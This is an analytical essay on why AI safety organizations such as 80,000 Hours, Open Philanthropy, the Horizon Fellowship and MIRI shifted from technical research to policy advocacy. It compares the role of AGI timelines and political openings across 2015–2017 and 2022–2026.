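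The revised article did quote Biden and Schumer on the need to deal with AI, from speeches given in the previous few weeks. It also suggested that, because attention to AI had grown, people might do better to get experience directly related to AI. 80,000 Hours' career review, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, got a similar update that year. It mentioned ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot in its first sentence, and said that discussion of catastrophic risk was "potentially opening up opportunities for policy". It still advised people early in their careers to build career capital instead of aiming for a particular job. 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy, though at least five new campaign groups started that year. The review conveyed little urgency, since it expected the different kinds of governance work to matter over "the coming years and decades".

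### Policy overtakes technical research

In August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to first place on its list of career paths, and technical safety research fell to second (*Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, 2024).

It gave nine reasons. The number of policy jobs had risen sharply, and governments were "more poised to take action now than they appeared" a few years before. Policy was still the less developed field. Industry had begun to push back against safety rules, so the field might need more people to argue for them. Governance would also help with misuse and other dangers that alignment research doesn't address. Even if there were a technical breakthrough, rules would be needed to ensure companies used it. Only one of the nine reasons was about the speed of AI progress. As progress accelerated and competition grew,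 it was becoming clearer that strategic decisions might be needed to give technical safety work more time.

80,000 Hours also reported knowing many people with technical talent and track records who were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. These are the people whose move needs explaining, but nobody asked them why they expected to make a bigger difference in governance. They could have given that answer because they thought alignment research would finish too late, or because they had recently found lawmakers willing to help.

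The listed reasons lean toward political opportunity, but career advisers would have included the number of jobs no matter how short they thought AI timelines were, because they can't usefully send people into a field with no vacancies.

An AGI timeline became central to 80,000 Hours' strategy only in 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), Bowerman, the policy specialist from 2019, announced on 20 March that the whole organization would concentrate on AGI. According to the version on its own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago".

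The announcement also mentioned a window of opportunity, by which it meant the period "before laws and norms are set in place". Unlike Kingdon's window, this one did not depend on officials being friendly, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order two months earlier. The deadline was also a reason to work on AI rather than other causes, but not a reason to choose policy over technical research. Moskovitz's remark about timelines had the same limitation.

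Later advice combined the two explanations. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* explained policy windows at length and warned that anyone who switched to an issue only after its window opened might be too late. For readers who expected the most important AI decisions within three to five years, it recommended faster routes: a congressional staff job, a fellowship, or a short master's degree instead of a doctorate.

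In its current page on government careers, *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because reaching a senior one takes so long. In 2023 it had listed starting low and climbing as a standard route. It now also recommends a six-day governance course from the training organization BlueDot Impact. This looks like shorter timelines influencing which policy work people choose, as Forethought's reasoning predicts. Even so, 80,000 Hours hasn't settled on one date for AGI. In an interview recorded in May (Qureshi, 2026), its co-founder Benjamin Todd planned around three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that a new graduate and a senior official should time their efforts differently.

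The organization therefore first justified policy work as preparation, then cited jobs and willing governments, and later cited short AI timelines. For this organization at least, short timelines came too late to be the public reason for ranking policy first. They might have been a private reason, since staff forecasts shortened at some point between 2020 and 2025 and the announcement doesn't give the year.

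### The fellowship that became Horizon

The Horizon Fellowship pays for people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, traced the idea to 2019, when he was helping to recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky, and few programs offered that experience.

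Open Philanthropy agreed to try a solution, and in 2021 it invited applications, due by 15 September, for a Technology Policy Fellowship. It wanted to expand the community of people working at the intersection of American policy and its own "longtermism-motivated work, especially in AI and biosecurity". In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort. At the $105,000 salary most fellows received by late 2023, that would pay about 27 people for a year, with nothing left for training or administration. Zwetsloot ran the project as a consultant, then launched the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 as a separate nonprofit to take it over.

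Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy gets made, then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for a placement of one or two years. Zwetsloot said fellows and hosts decided together what to work on. One fellow helped run a federal program that gave out free COVID tests and masks, and others studied biotechnology in Russia or ways to audit AI tools for equity.

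A fellowship that was taking applications in September 2021 can't be a response to ChatGPT, the Bletchley summit, or the fall in the Metaculus forecasts the following spring. Its designers could still have had short timelines, but training newcomers and placing them for a year or two in the hope that they will stay in public service works slowly, so it is an odd choice for anyone who expects to run out of time. The biosecurity half of the program also needs a different explanation, because a forecast about AI gives little reason to place someone at the Center for Health Security, one of the first hosts.

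Preparation explains the fellowship better. Its founders expected government to need technical advice eventually but did not know when. This is a version of the opportunity explanation in which people prepare before the opportunity arrives.

### Places, applicants and host offices

Horizon's fellowship grew after 2022, but this could be because donors paid for more places, more people applied, or more offices wanted a fellow.

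| Program | Date | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Mid-2025 | Over 85 current and former fellows |
| Horizon Fellowship | Mid-2026 | Over 100 current and former fellows |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | By early 2026 | 45 participants in its second cohort |
| TechCongress | 2026 | 15 fellows, in its 16th cohort |
| NobleReach Scholars | 2025 | 28 places, over 1,000 applicants |

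The first total comes from Horizon's call for its 2026 cohort and averages about 21 fellows a year if a cohort started every year from 2022 to 2025. The second comes from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Both are rounded minimums, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the latest cohort.

The number of fellowship places mostly reflects funding. Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that fellowships were too small to meet demand from talented people who wanted to join or managers who wanted to hire them. If so, an extra grant would have produced more fellows even if nobody had become more worried about AI and no office had become more interested. Larger cohorts are therefore evidence about donors. The largest donor's reasons for spending more on catastrophic risks included FTX's collapse as well as timelines and politics.

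A surge in applications to AI policy fellowships might mean that people fear AI is close, but government technology fellowships attract many applicants anyway. Stanish (2025) reported in *Applications for the 2026 Cohort of NobleReach Scholars Are Now Open* that a general program of this kind accepted fewer than 3% of its applicants. It placed them in jobs unrelated to preventing human extinction, such as technology roles for Oklahoma City and the New Mexico courts. To learn anything about timelines from applications to Horizon, one would have to compare their growth with growth at a program like this one, and ideally read the applicants' essays.

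Requests from host offices are the best evidence of political opportunity, because they come from the officials themselves. The first cycle began in 2021 and, according to Zwetsloot, was enough to show real demand from policy organizations. At least some offices therefore wanted technical help before ChatGPT made AI a political subject. The older fellowships also suggest that this demand predates ChatGPT. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announced a 16th cohort in 2026, with fellows advising on energy and data privacy as well as AI.

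However, a congressional office or federal agency can take a fellow without caring much about AI, because a 1970 law lets a nonprofit pay the fellow's salary. An office shows stronger interest when it starts paying. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full time, but that fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law best known for subsidizing American chip factories. The committee wanted expertise for reasons that had little to do with extinction risk or ChatGPT.

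Shorter AI timelines and political opportunity both contributed to all three kinds of growth after 2022, so we can't separate their effects by looking at Horizon's later expansion. That expansion includes its newest program, the Career Accelerator, which launched in April 2025. It offers part-time remote training, mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people at any career stage who want to work in AI policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, with a February 2026 deadline, described plans for three or four cohorts a year and 100 to 150 participants.

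A quick program for experienced people that concentrates on AI and leaves out biotechnology would suit an organization that thought time was short. The program also began three months after Biden's order ended, when a simple version of the opportunity explanation would predict cuts. But remote training costs much less per person than a year's salary, and the federal government was still making decisions about AI after dropping one set of rules. Horizon doesn't say in its advertisements which of these reasons mattered.

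The fellowship's basic arrangement was much the same in November 2025 as in 2021, though someone who knows it only from 80,000 Hours' advice of that month could also see it as a product of short timelines.

### Politico's investigation and the replies

In October 2023, Politico's long and hostile article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

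Critics said this network pushed policymakers in Washington to worry about extinction and neglect the harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave bias, misinformation, and problems with copyright and privacy as examples. Raji also argued that licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

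Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the organization "did not play an active role" in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were its consultants. He said it also funded people who didn't share its worries about catastrophe, and that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not steer fellows to particular congressional offices. A month later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies.

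Early evidence from the program complicates the reply about screening. In an August 2021 question session, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they were "particularly excited to support fellows who share OP's focus" on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. The first application form asked candidates how their plans aligned with the funder's goals, according to answers posted under Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. Politico found a similar preference in an August 2022 document, which also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share a worldview. This evidence shows that the first rounds preferred people with the funder's interests and that Horizon later removed the language about this preference from its website, but it does not prove that anyone rejected a skeptic.

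Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, told Fortune's readers that Open Philanthropy was working "covertly" and treated the story as one about tech industry lobbying. But Politico had found much of its information in the biographies on Horizon's own website. The main donor, Moskovitz, also promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. That doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it makes greed an unlikely motive.

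### Did funded staff help create the opening?

If Politico was right about the network's influence, Open Philanthropy's money partly created Washington's interest in extinction risk. This makes the political opportunity explanation more circular than it seemed from public letters and statements alone. A senator's question about catastrophic risk is less independent evidence that politicians had become receptive if someone paid by a safety funder helped write it.

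MIRI's chief executive took an invitation to Schumer's December 2023 forum as a sign of how far politics had moved. But the Senate's interest did not come entirely from outside the safety field. At least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, had attended an earlier forum that September, though nobody has shown that a fellow suggested inviting MIRI.

The timing limits how much the fellows could have influenced Congress. Schumer launched his plan for AI legislation on 21 June 2023, and Horizon's new fellows were only starting work that summer, according to a Horizon post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. A few from the first cohort were already in place. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and Heinrich's said senior aides supervised theirs. Congress would almost certainly have taken up AI in 2023 without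 them, because ChatGPT was famous and the heads of the largest companies were asking for regulation.

They could more easily have affected which dangers Congress discussed. The clearest example in Politico's article is Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND who was not a Horizon fellow. He wrote in an April 2023 email that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk that same month. RAND said its funders had no influence on its recommendations. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Licensing had other powerful supporters, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, so it's hard to say what would have been different without the money.

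Much of that money also predated the political opening. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. If those grants helped make Congress receptive in 2023, then Open Philanthropy helped create the opening, and the cause of its move into policy was whatever had persuaded it to make the grants years earlier. MIRI and PauseAI had funded none of this, so for them the opening was an outside change they could respond to.

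Open Philanthropy's critics also responded to Congress's interest in AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, described a feeling that "we get one shot" before Congress loses interest in a technology. In late September 2023, several civil rights and consumer groups held their own Capitol Hill briefing on the harms of existing AI systems. They went because Congress was paying attention and they feared somebody else would use up the time, not because they were acting on a forecast of transformative AI.

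## The comparison with 2015–2017, when prominent people also took notice

Years before ChatGPT, famous people had warned about AI and a White House had asked for advice about it. Between 2014 and 2017, worries about advanced AI reached newspapers, technology executives and the president, yet safety organizations put most of their effort into research and did very little lobbying. If attention from powerful people were enough to bring these organizations into policy, they should have moved then.

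### From *Superintelligence* to the Asilomar principles

Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine much smarter than people could be extremely hard to control. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Musk called AI humankind's "biggest existential threat", according to Futurism's *Elon Musk-Backed Future of Life Institute Gives Out $7 Million in Funding*, and Bill Gates said he was concerned too.

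In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a small group of volunteers, brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks. The open letter that followed called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. By the end of the year it had over 8,600 signatures, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The signers included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he was moved by seeing so many leading AI researchers agree that safety mattered.

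In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. Under these principles, developers should cooperate instead of cutting corners on safety, and researchers and policymakers should talk to each other. They included no proposal for any particular law.

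### What safety organizations asked the White House for

In May 2016 the White House science office announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. It then asked the public for information and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts many of them, including those from three safety organizations.

Bostrom's institute listed four research topics ready for funding. One was how to stop a learning system from resisting human interruption, which it might do if interruptions reduced its future reward. The Future of Life Institute asked for more money for safety research. Soares, replying for MIRI, wanted policymakers eventually to encourage AI developers to cooperate instead of racing. But he wrote, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space", citing the uncertainty about AI's future and the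 good that AI research could do.

Among the replies that MIRI excerpted, the idea closest to regulation came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers. It suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could oversee them. But the association also wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, and that successes like AlphaGo had given people a false idea of what AI could do.

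The White House published its conclusions on 12 October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not those concerns were justified. It recommended addressing the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

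This argument holds only for policies that are useful against both kinds of risk. It fails for measures aimed at systems that don't exist yet, such as the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, which is worth having mainly if more powerful models might be dangerous. But nobody had proposed such a measure to the council, at least in the safety groups' published excerpts.

MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable. MIRI had asked for research and no broad regulation, and the White House agreed on both. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) noted that the administration was not pushing for broad regulation and had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators. The White House's follow-up that December, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), dealt with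 jobs.

### Where the Future of Life Institute's grants went

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in a first round of grants. About 300 applicants had asked for a total of $105 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

The institute's annual report lists 37 grants, worth $6.7 million in total. (The institute has also given the total as $7.1 million and $6.5 million.) They divide roughly as follows, next to the split that the institute expected in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), its call for proposals:

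| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% | About 50% |
| Policy, strategy, law, economics and ethics | 10 | $2.47 million | 37% | About 35% |
| Training | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% | About 15% |

Some grants could go in either of the first two rows. For example, the policy share rises to 40% if a $200,000 project on AI threats to the financial system counts as policy.

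The largest grant affects the policy share much more. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a strategic research center shared by Oxford and Cambridge, and the table counts all of it as policy. But the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described its purpose as both policy and technical research. The other nine grants in that row make up about 15% of the total, so the true share for policy and related subjects is between 15% and 37%.

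Even by the lower figure, the field's first big grant program gave policy work some of its money. By the upper figure, policy's share of the money in 2015 was larger than the share of the field's staff who did non-technical work in 2022, which was about a quarter. The money was for different things than in 2023. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control of AI weapons. The grant closest to lobbying was $69,000, about 1% of the total, for a one-day summit in Washington meant to put AI's effect on employment on the national agenda.

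The call for proposals also shows that the policy research was at an early stage. Any center that won a grant was to work out which AI policies were worth studying, how to judge them, and which were best. An organization that already had a bill in mind would not have needed to fund this work.

### Open Philanthropy's case for AI risk in 2016

For years Karnofsky thought that if MIRI's worries were sound, more AI experts would share them. He expected those experts to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes his surprise at the book's good reception, and how reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that researchers had no strong unstated counterargument; most of them hadn't thought about the problem. During 2015 he also "significantly changed" his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

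By 2016, therefore, Open Philanthropy's leader, Karnofsky, had revised his timelines and the subject had become respectable, both only recently. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made the case for treating AI risk as a major priority, he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident in this figure and said he could defend 1% much more firmly. He also thought the technology might easily be more than a century away.

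The letter introducing the White House report called broadly human-level AI "very unlikely" in the same twenty years. This barely conflicts with Karnofsky's forecast, since a 10% chance is unlikely. But Karnofsky was choosing where a donor's money could do the most good, and he thought a 10% chance of something that important was enough to justify a large share of his senior staff's time.

Karnofsky and the White House also agreed about regulation. He thought that regulating AI at that point would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow useful systems that posed little danger or push research underground or abroad. He was even wary of paying people to think about misuse, since they would have an incentive to attract attention and so make premature regulation more likely. But he wanted more institutions studying policy, and was willing to fund careful public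 analysis of when governments should step in, even if the answer was "not for the foreseeable future".

His forecast was much too long to favor policy by itself. If he had given transformative AI exactly a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, spread evenly, he would have given it a 5% chance within ten years and a 1.5% chance within three. The chance that it was more than three years away would then be only about 1.04 times the chance that it was more than ten years away, whereas the invented example above needed a factor of more than five. It is therefore unsurprising that new timelines led him to fund AI safety but not to lobby, and his case is weak evidence of what a much shorter forecast would have done.

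Most of the field's growth in these years was in research. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists for 2016 an influential paper on concrete safety problems, a new research center on human-compatible AI, and more safety work at OpenAI. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, a yearly review of the field's charities, still said that progress had to come from persuading AI researchers with good technical work, "not popular/political work".

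### Autonomous weapons and the Finnish report

There were exceptions. In July 2015, seven months after its Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute helped publish an open letter calling for an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. By the end of the year, more than 22,000 people had signed it, including over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers.

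The weapons letter fits both main explanations. The campaign had a clear proposal, and governments were already discussing such weapons at the United Nations. The letter also warned that these weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, so campaigners faced a near deadline that they didn't face with superintelligence.

According to an update from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Sebastian Farquhar and his co-authors published a policy report on existential risk as part of the institute's project with the Finnish government. *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017) included a section on AI and told diplomats that the median respondent in a survey of AI experts saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. But its main recommendations concerned geoengineering research, planning for engineered pandemics, and building international support for reducing existential risk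 in general. Although the report had a foreign ministry's attention, it asked for nothing specific to AI.

In July 2017 Musk went further than the organizations he had funded, urging American state governors to regulate AI before something went wrong. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI shared much of his worry but did not turn his appeal into a legislative campaign.

### Why they did so little lobbying

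Long timelines explain some of this restraint, most plausibly at Open Philanthropy. They explain less at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord's private exercise in 2017 produced a middle forecast of 2034. A year earlier, the institute had answered the White House with a list of research topics, much as organizations with longer timelines did. It did more policy work than most, including the Finnish report and a workshop on how bad actors might use AI, so its staff's forecasts may have had some influence, but they did not turn it into a lobbying group.

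The lack of concrete proposals is the best supported of the reasons. The Future of Life Institute was paying a center to find out which policies were good, and the Finnish report contained no policy proposals for AI. In September 2017 Carrick Flynn wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that the main research questions were so tangled and poorly defined that most newcomers could not usefully work on them. Flynn later marked the post as no longer endorsed. The weapons campaign shows that at least one of these organizations was willing to campaign when it knew what to ask for.

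Fear of bad regulation is harder to separate from timelines. People who call a law premature think the danger it addresses is still some way off, so part of this fear would disappear if the danger seemed close. In America the fear was also exaggerated, since the White House was not considering broad regulation. Still, when Open Philanthropy made its 2015 grant, it worried that even research on AI risk might provoke counterproductive rules, and in 2016 Karnofsky called premature regulation "already a live risk".

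Another part of the fear did not depend on timelines. Karnofsky expected AI researchers who opposed regulation to become hostile to any talk of risk if they thought it would lead to regulation. He had good grounds for this, since the researchers' own association told the White House that "false perceptions of threat" should not curtail AI research. The safety field had only just persuaded some academics to take it seriously, and it needed them for the technical work. Asking for laws in 2016 could have driven them away.

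There were also very few people to do the lobbying. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014 and about $6.6 million in 2016, and projects focused mainly on outreach were still small. The Future of Life Institute relied on volunteers. Karnofsky thought that no academic field contained the relevant experts, because the risks combined technical and social questions that no field was responsible for. But answering the White House took little effort, and two MIRI researchers did so. A shortage of staff can explain why there was no campaign in Washington, but not why one of those researchers argued against broad regulation.

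### Whether it was a political opening

Officials sought proposals in 2016, which is one of the two conditions for a political opening. They held five workshops, asked the public for comments and set up a subcommittee with members from across the government, all before most safety groups had any presence in Washington.

Governments were unlikely to act on advanced AI, though. Obama told Wired that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had directed his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would indicate its approach, and expected that if it was decades away, later generations would see it in time and work out what to do. His administration had three months left when the council reported, and the next one was not obliged to continue the work. In Europe, the European Parliament asked in February 2017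 for proposals on civil law rules for robots. This was a real opening for legislation, but it mostly concerned liability for damage caused by robots.

If 2016 counts as a political opening, then opportunity alone was not enough to make safety organizations ask for laws. They had an invitation from the White House and used it to ask for research. Something else had to change first. Shorter timelines are one candidate, but so are better proposals and more staff, so this comparison does not establish the timeline explanation.

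If only scientists and executives took notice in 2015–2017, we can learn little from that period about whether shorter timelines or political opportunity moves organizations into policy, because both were missing. Most forecasts were long and officials were not ready to act, so both explanations predict little lobbying, which is what happened.

The second reading is closer to the truth about regulation, but the attention did create an opening for research. Academics were newly willing to apply for safety grants, a billionaire was willing to pay for them, and the White House endorsed more research on long-term questions. Safety organizations acted quickly, and the first grants were announced less than six months after the Puerto Rico conference. In Kingdon's terms, they already had a solution, funding research, and they attached it to the problem as soon as people noticed the problem.

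On either reading, MIRI and the leader of Open Philanthropy had to change their minds about whether strong rules would help before a friendlier government could bring them into policy as advocates of such rules. In 2016 both thought broad regulation would probably be a mistake. If a senator had offered them a bill, they might have gone to Washington to narrow or stop it, much as ControlAI later went to Bletchley to keep a policy out of the final text, but they would hardly have campaigned for it.

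### Other differences between the two periods

Timelines and politics were not the only things that changed between the two waves of attention.

| | 2015–2017 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $6.6 million for the whole field in 2016 | About $25 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy's technical grants alone |
| Products | AlphaGo, which the public could watch but not use | ChatGPT, which anyone could try for free |
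| Best-known warnings | Hawking, Musk and Gates, none of them AI researchers | The heads of leading AI companies, with Hinton and Bengio |
| What the main open letters asked for | Research, and a ban on some weapons | A pause, and treating extinction risk as a global priority |
| AI researchers' even-odds date for machines better at every task | 2061 | 2047 |
| Policy ideas | A call for research into which policies were worth studying | Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, still short on detail |
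| White House position | Long-term concerns should barely affect policy | Reporting rules for the most powerful models |

The arrival of a usable product probably mattered most for politicians. In 2016 a member of Congress had to take a philosopher's word, or Musk's, that AI might one day become dangerous, but in 2023 the same member could type a question into ChatGPT and get a fluent answer. The people giving the warnings had also changed. In 2016 the AI researchers' association could dismiss the alarm as coming from "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines", but it could no longer do so once Hinton and the heads of the companies had signed the extinction statement.

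There was also more to regulate by 2023. A handful of companies were training general-purpose models, and officials could measure the computing power involved, so they could write a rule that applied only to the largest models. AlphaGo played one board game, and in 2016 it would have been hard to write a law that covered its dangerous successors but spared ordinary software.

Because of these differences, comparing the two periods can't isolate a single cause of the later move. Events between them also suggest that money and staff mattered independently. Open Philanthropy gave its first $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology before ChatGPT existed, when there was little sign that policymakers in Washington cared about superintelligence. That was more than eight times what the entire safety field had spent in 2016.

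## What would end each strategy, and what happened after 2024

By 2024, safety organizations had the policy staff, draft proposals and donors they had lacked in 2016, but then American politics turned against them. Whether each organization stayed in policy, left or changed what it asked for should depend partly on why it had entered policy work.

### When research becomes the better choice again

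The invented example from earlier also gives exit conditions if we run it backwards. In that example, research takes ten years and has a 10% chance of success, and a policy campaign takes three years. For any forecast, there is a break-even chance of success for policy, and below it research is the better choice:

break-even = 10% × chance AI is more than ten years away ÷ chance AI is more than three years away

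| Forecast | More than ten years away | More than three years away | Break-even for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long timelines | 85% | 97% | 8.8% |
| Moderately shorter | 70% | 95% | 7.4% |
| Severely shorter | 10% | 70% | 1.4% |

Suppose two organizations are doing policy work while its chance of success is 10%, and then officials lose interest and the chance falls to 2%. The one with long timelines should go back to research. The one with severely short timelines should carry on, because 2% is still above its break-even. (No real organization would reorganize over a percentage point or two, since firing and rehiring people is expensive.)

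An organization that entered policy purely because of its timelines could leave if those timelines lengthened modestly. With policy at 2% and the severe forecast, research matches policy once the chance that AI is more than ten years away rises from 10% to 14%.

Timelines can also become too short for legislation. Say there is a 10% chance that AI is more than three years away, and a 70% chance that it is more than one year away. The three-year campaign is then worth 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, while a one-year project inside an AI company with a 1% chance of success is worth 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. Someone with this forecast should drop the bill and switch to work that could succeed within a year. That could still be policy work, since a president can sign an order and companies can agree to a pause much faster than Congress can pass a law.

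Because MIRI is more pessimistic about alignment, it would leave policy work under different conditions. If alignment needs thirty years, adding five years to the forecast still doesn't leave enough time to solve it. MIRI's staff might return to alignment research if there were a breakthrough, or if an actual halt to AI development gave them the time.

### Staying ready for the next opening

Jason Green-Lowe, who by 2025 ran the Center for AI Policy, described a third strategy in an appeal for donations. He wanted Congress to find his group's proposals "comfortable, serious, and well-understood", so that a plan would be ready whenever Congress decided to act. He wasn't trying to get the group's bill passed in any particular year. He thought Congress might act because of a grassroots movement, which would take years to build, or a "warning shot", a disaster that changed what Congress thought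 necessary.

Green-Lowe thought the safety movement had already wasted one opening. He wrote that warnings from people like Bengio and Altman had panicked Congress in spring 2023, but the movement had no concrete policy to offer and no advocacy network to support one. His group had announced itself that August as a way to use "this policy window", and less than two years later it was preparing for the next one.

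People who follow this strategy already expect government to be uninterested most of the time, so a hostile government wouldn't prove them wrong. But the strategy's chance of success depends on timelines. If an opening has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any given year, the chance of at least one is 65% over ten years but only 27% over three. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years should think that waiting will probably fail, unless they expect AI to do something alarming enough to create an opening.

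Hardly any organization has said publicly what would make it leave policy. MIRI came closest at the end of 2024, when it wrote that if its new work proved harder to fund than alignment research had been, it would have to "drastically change our plans and scale back our ambitions". This condition is about donors, and MIRI set none about forecasts or governments. Open Philanthropy mentioned both of the main causes in an October 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, which said that priorities would probably change as AI and politics changed. But it meant changes of goal within policy work, and it gave no circumstances in which the work would stop.

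### The federal reversal and the state laws

Political interest in AI safety began to fall before Trump returned to office. In his review of 2024, Berger wrote that there had been "less policy appetite" for AI safety than in 2023. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess risks before deployment and protected whistleblowers at AI companies, but the governor vetoed it. The Senate forums of 2023, one of which MIRI's chief executive attended, led to no meaningful legislation in 2024. A well-organized lobby against safety regulation also appeared.

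Berger hadn't expected so much opposition, and he wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overstepping. He noted that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilized at least some thoughtful and influential opponents. If he was right, the field partly undid the political opportunity it had helped create.

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order. France renamed its follow-up to the Bletchley summit the AI Action Summit, and Berger complained that it sidelined safety. That February, Fortune (2025) reported fears of cuts at the American AI Safety Institute and quoted Green-Lowe's warning that the cuts would severely damage the government's ability to address AI safety.

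Congress was more inactive than hostile. Kraus, in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, listed the laws it had passed since December 2023, including ones on nonconsensual intimate images, nuclear power and the environmental review of chip factories. Bipartisan bills on AI whistleblowers, AI security incidents and federal oversight of the most capable models had all failed to pass. According to Green-Lowe, two long congressional reports on AI used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes that dismissed the risk. When his group raised a ban or pause on superintelligence, he said, staffers responded with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. But he pointed out that this Congress had passed unusually few laws of any kind.

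Some state legislatures were much more willing to pass AI safety laws. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, co-sponsored California's next attempt, SB 53, and worked closely with the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy. Both bills became law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's rules, which take effect in January 2027, set a 72-hour reporting deadline. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

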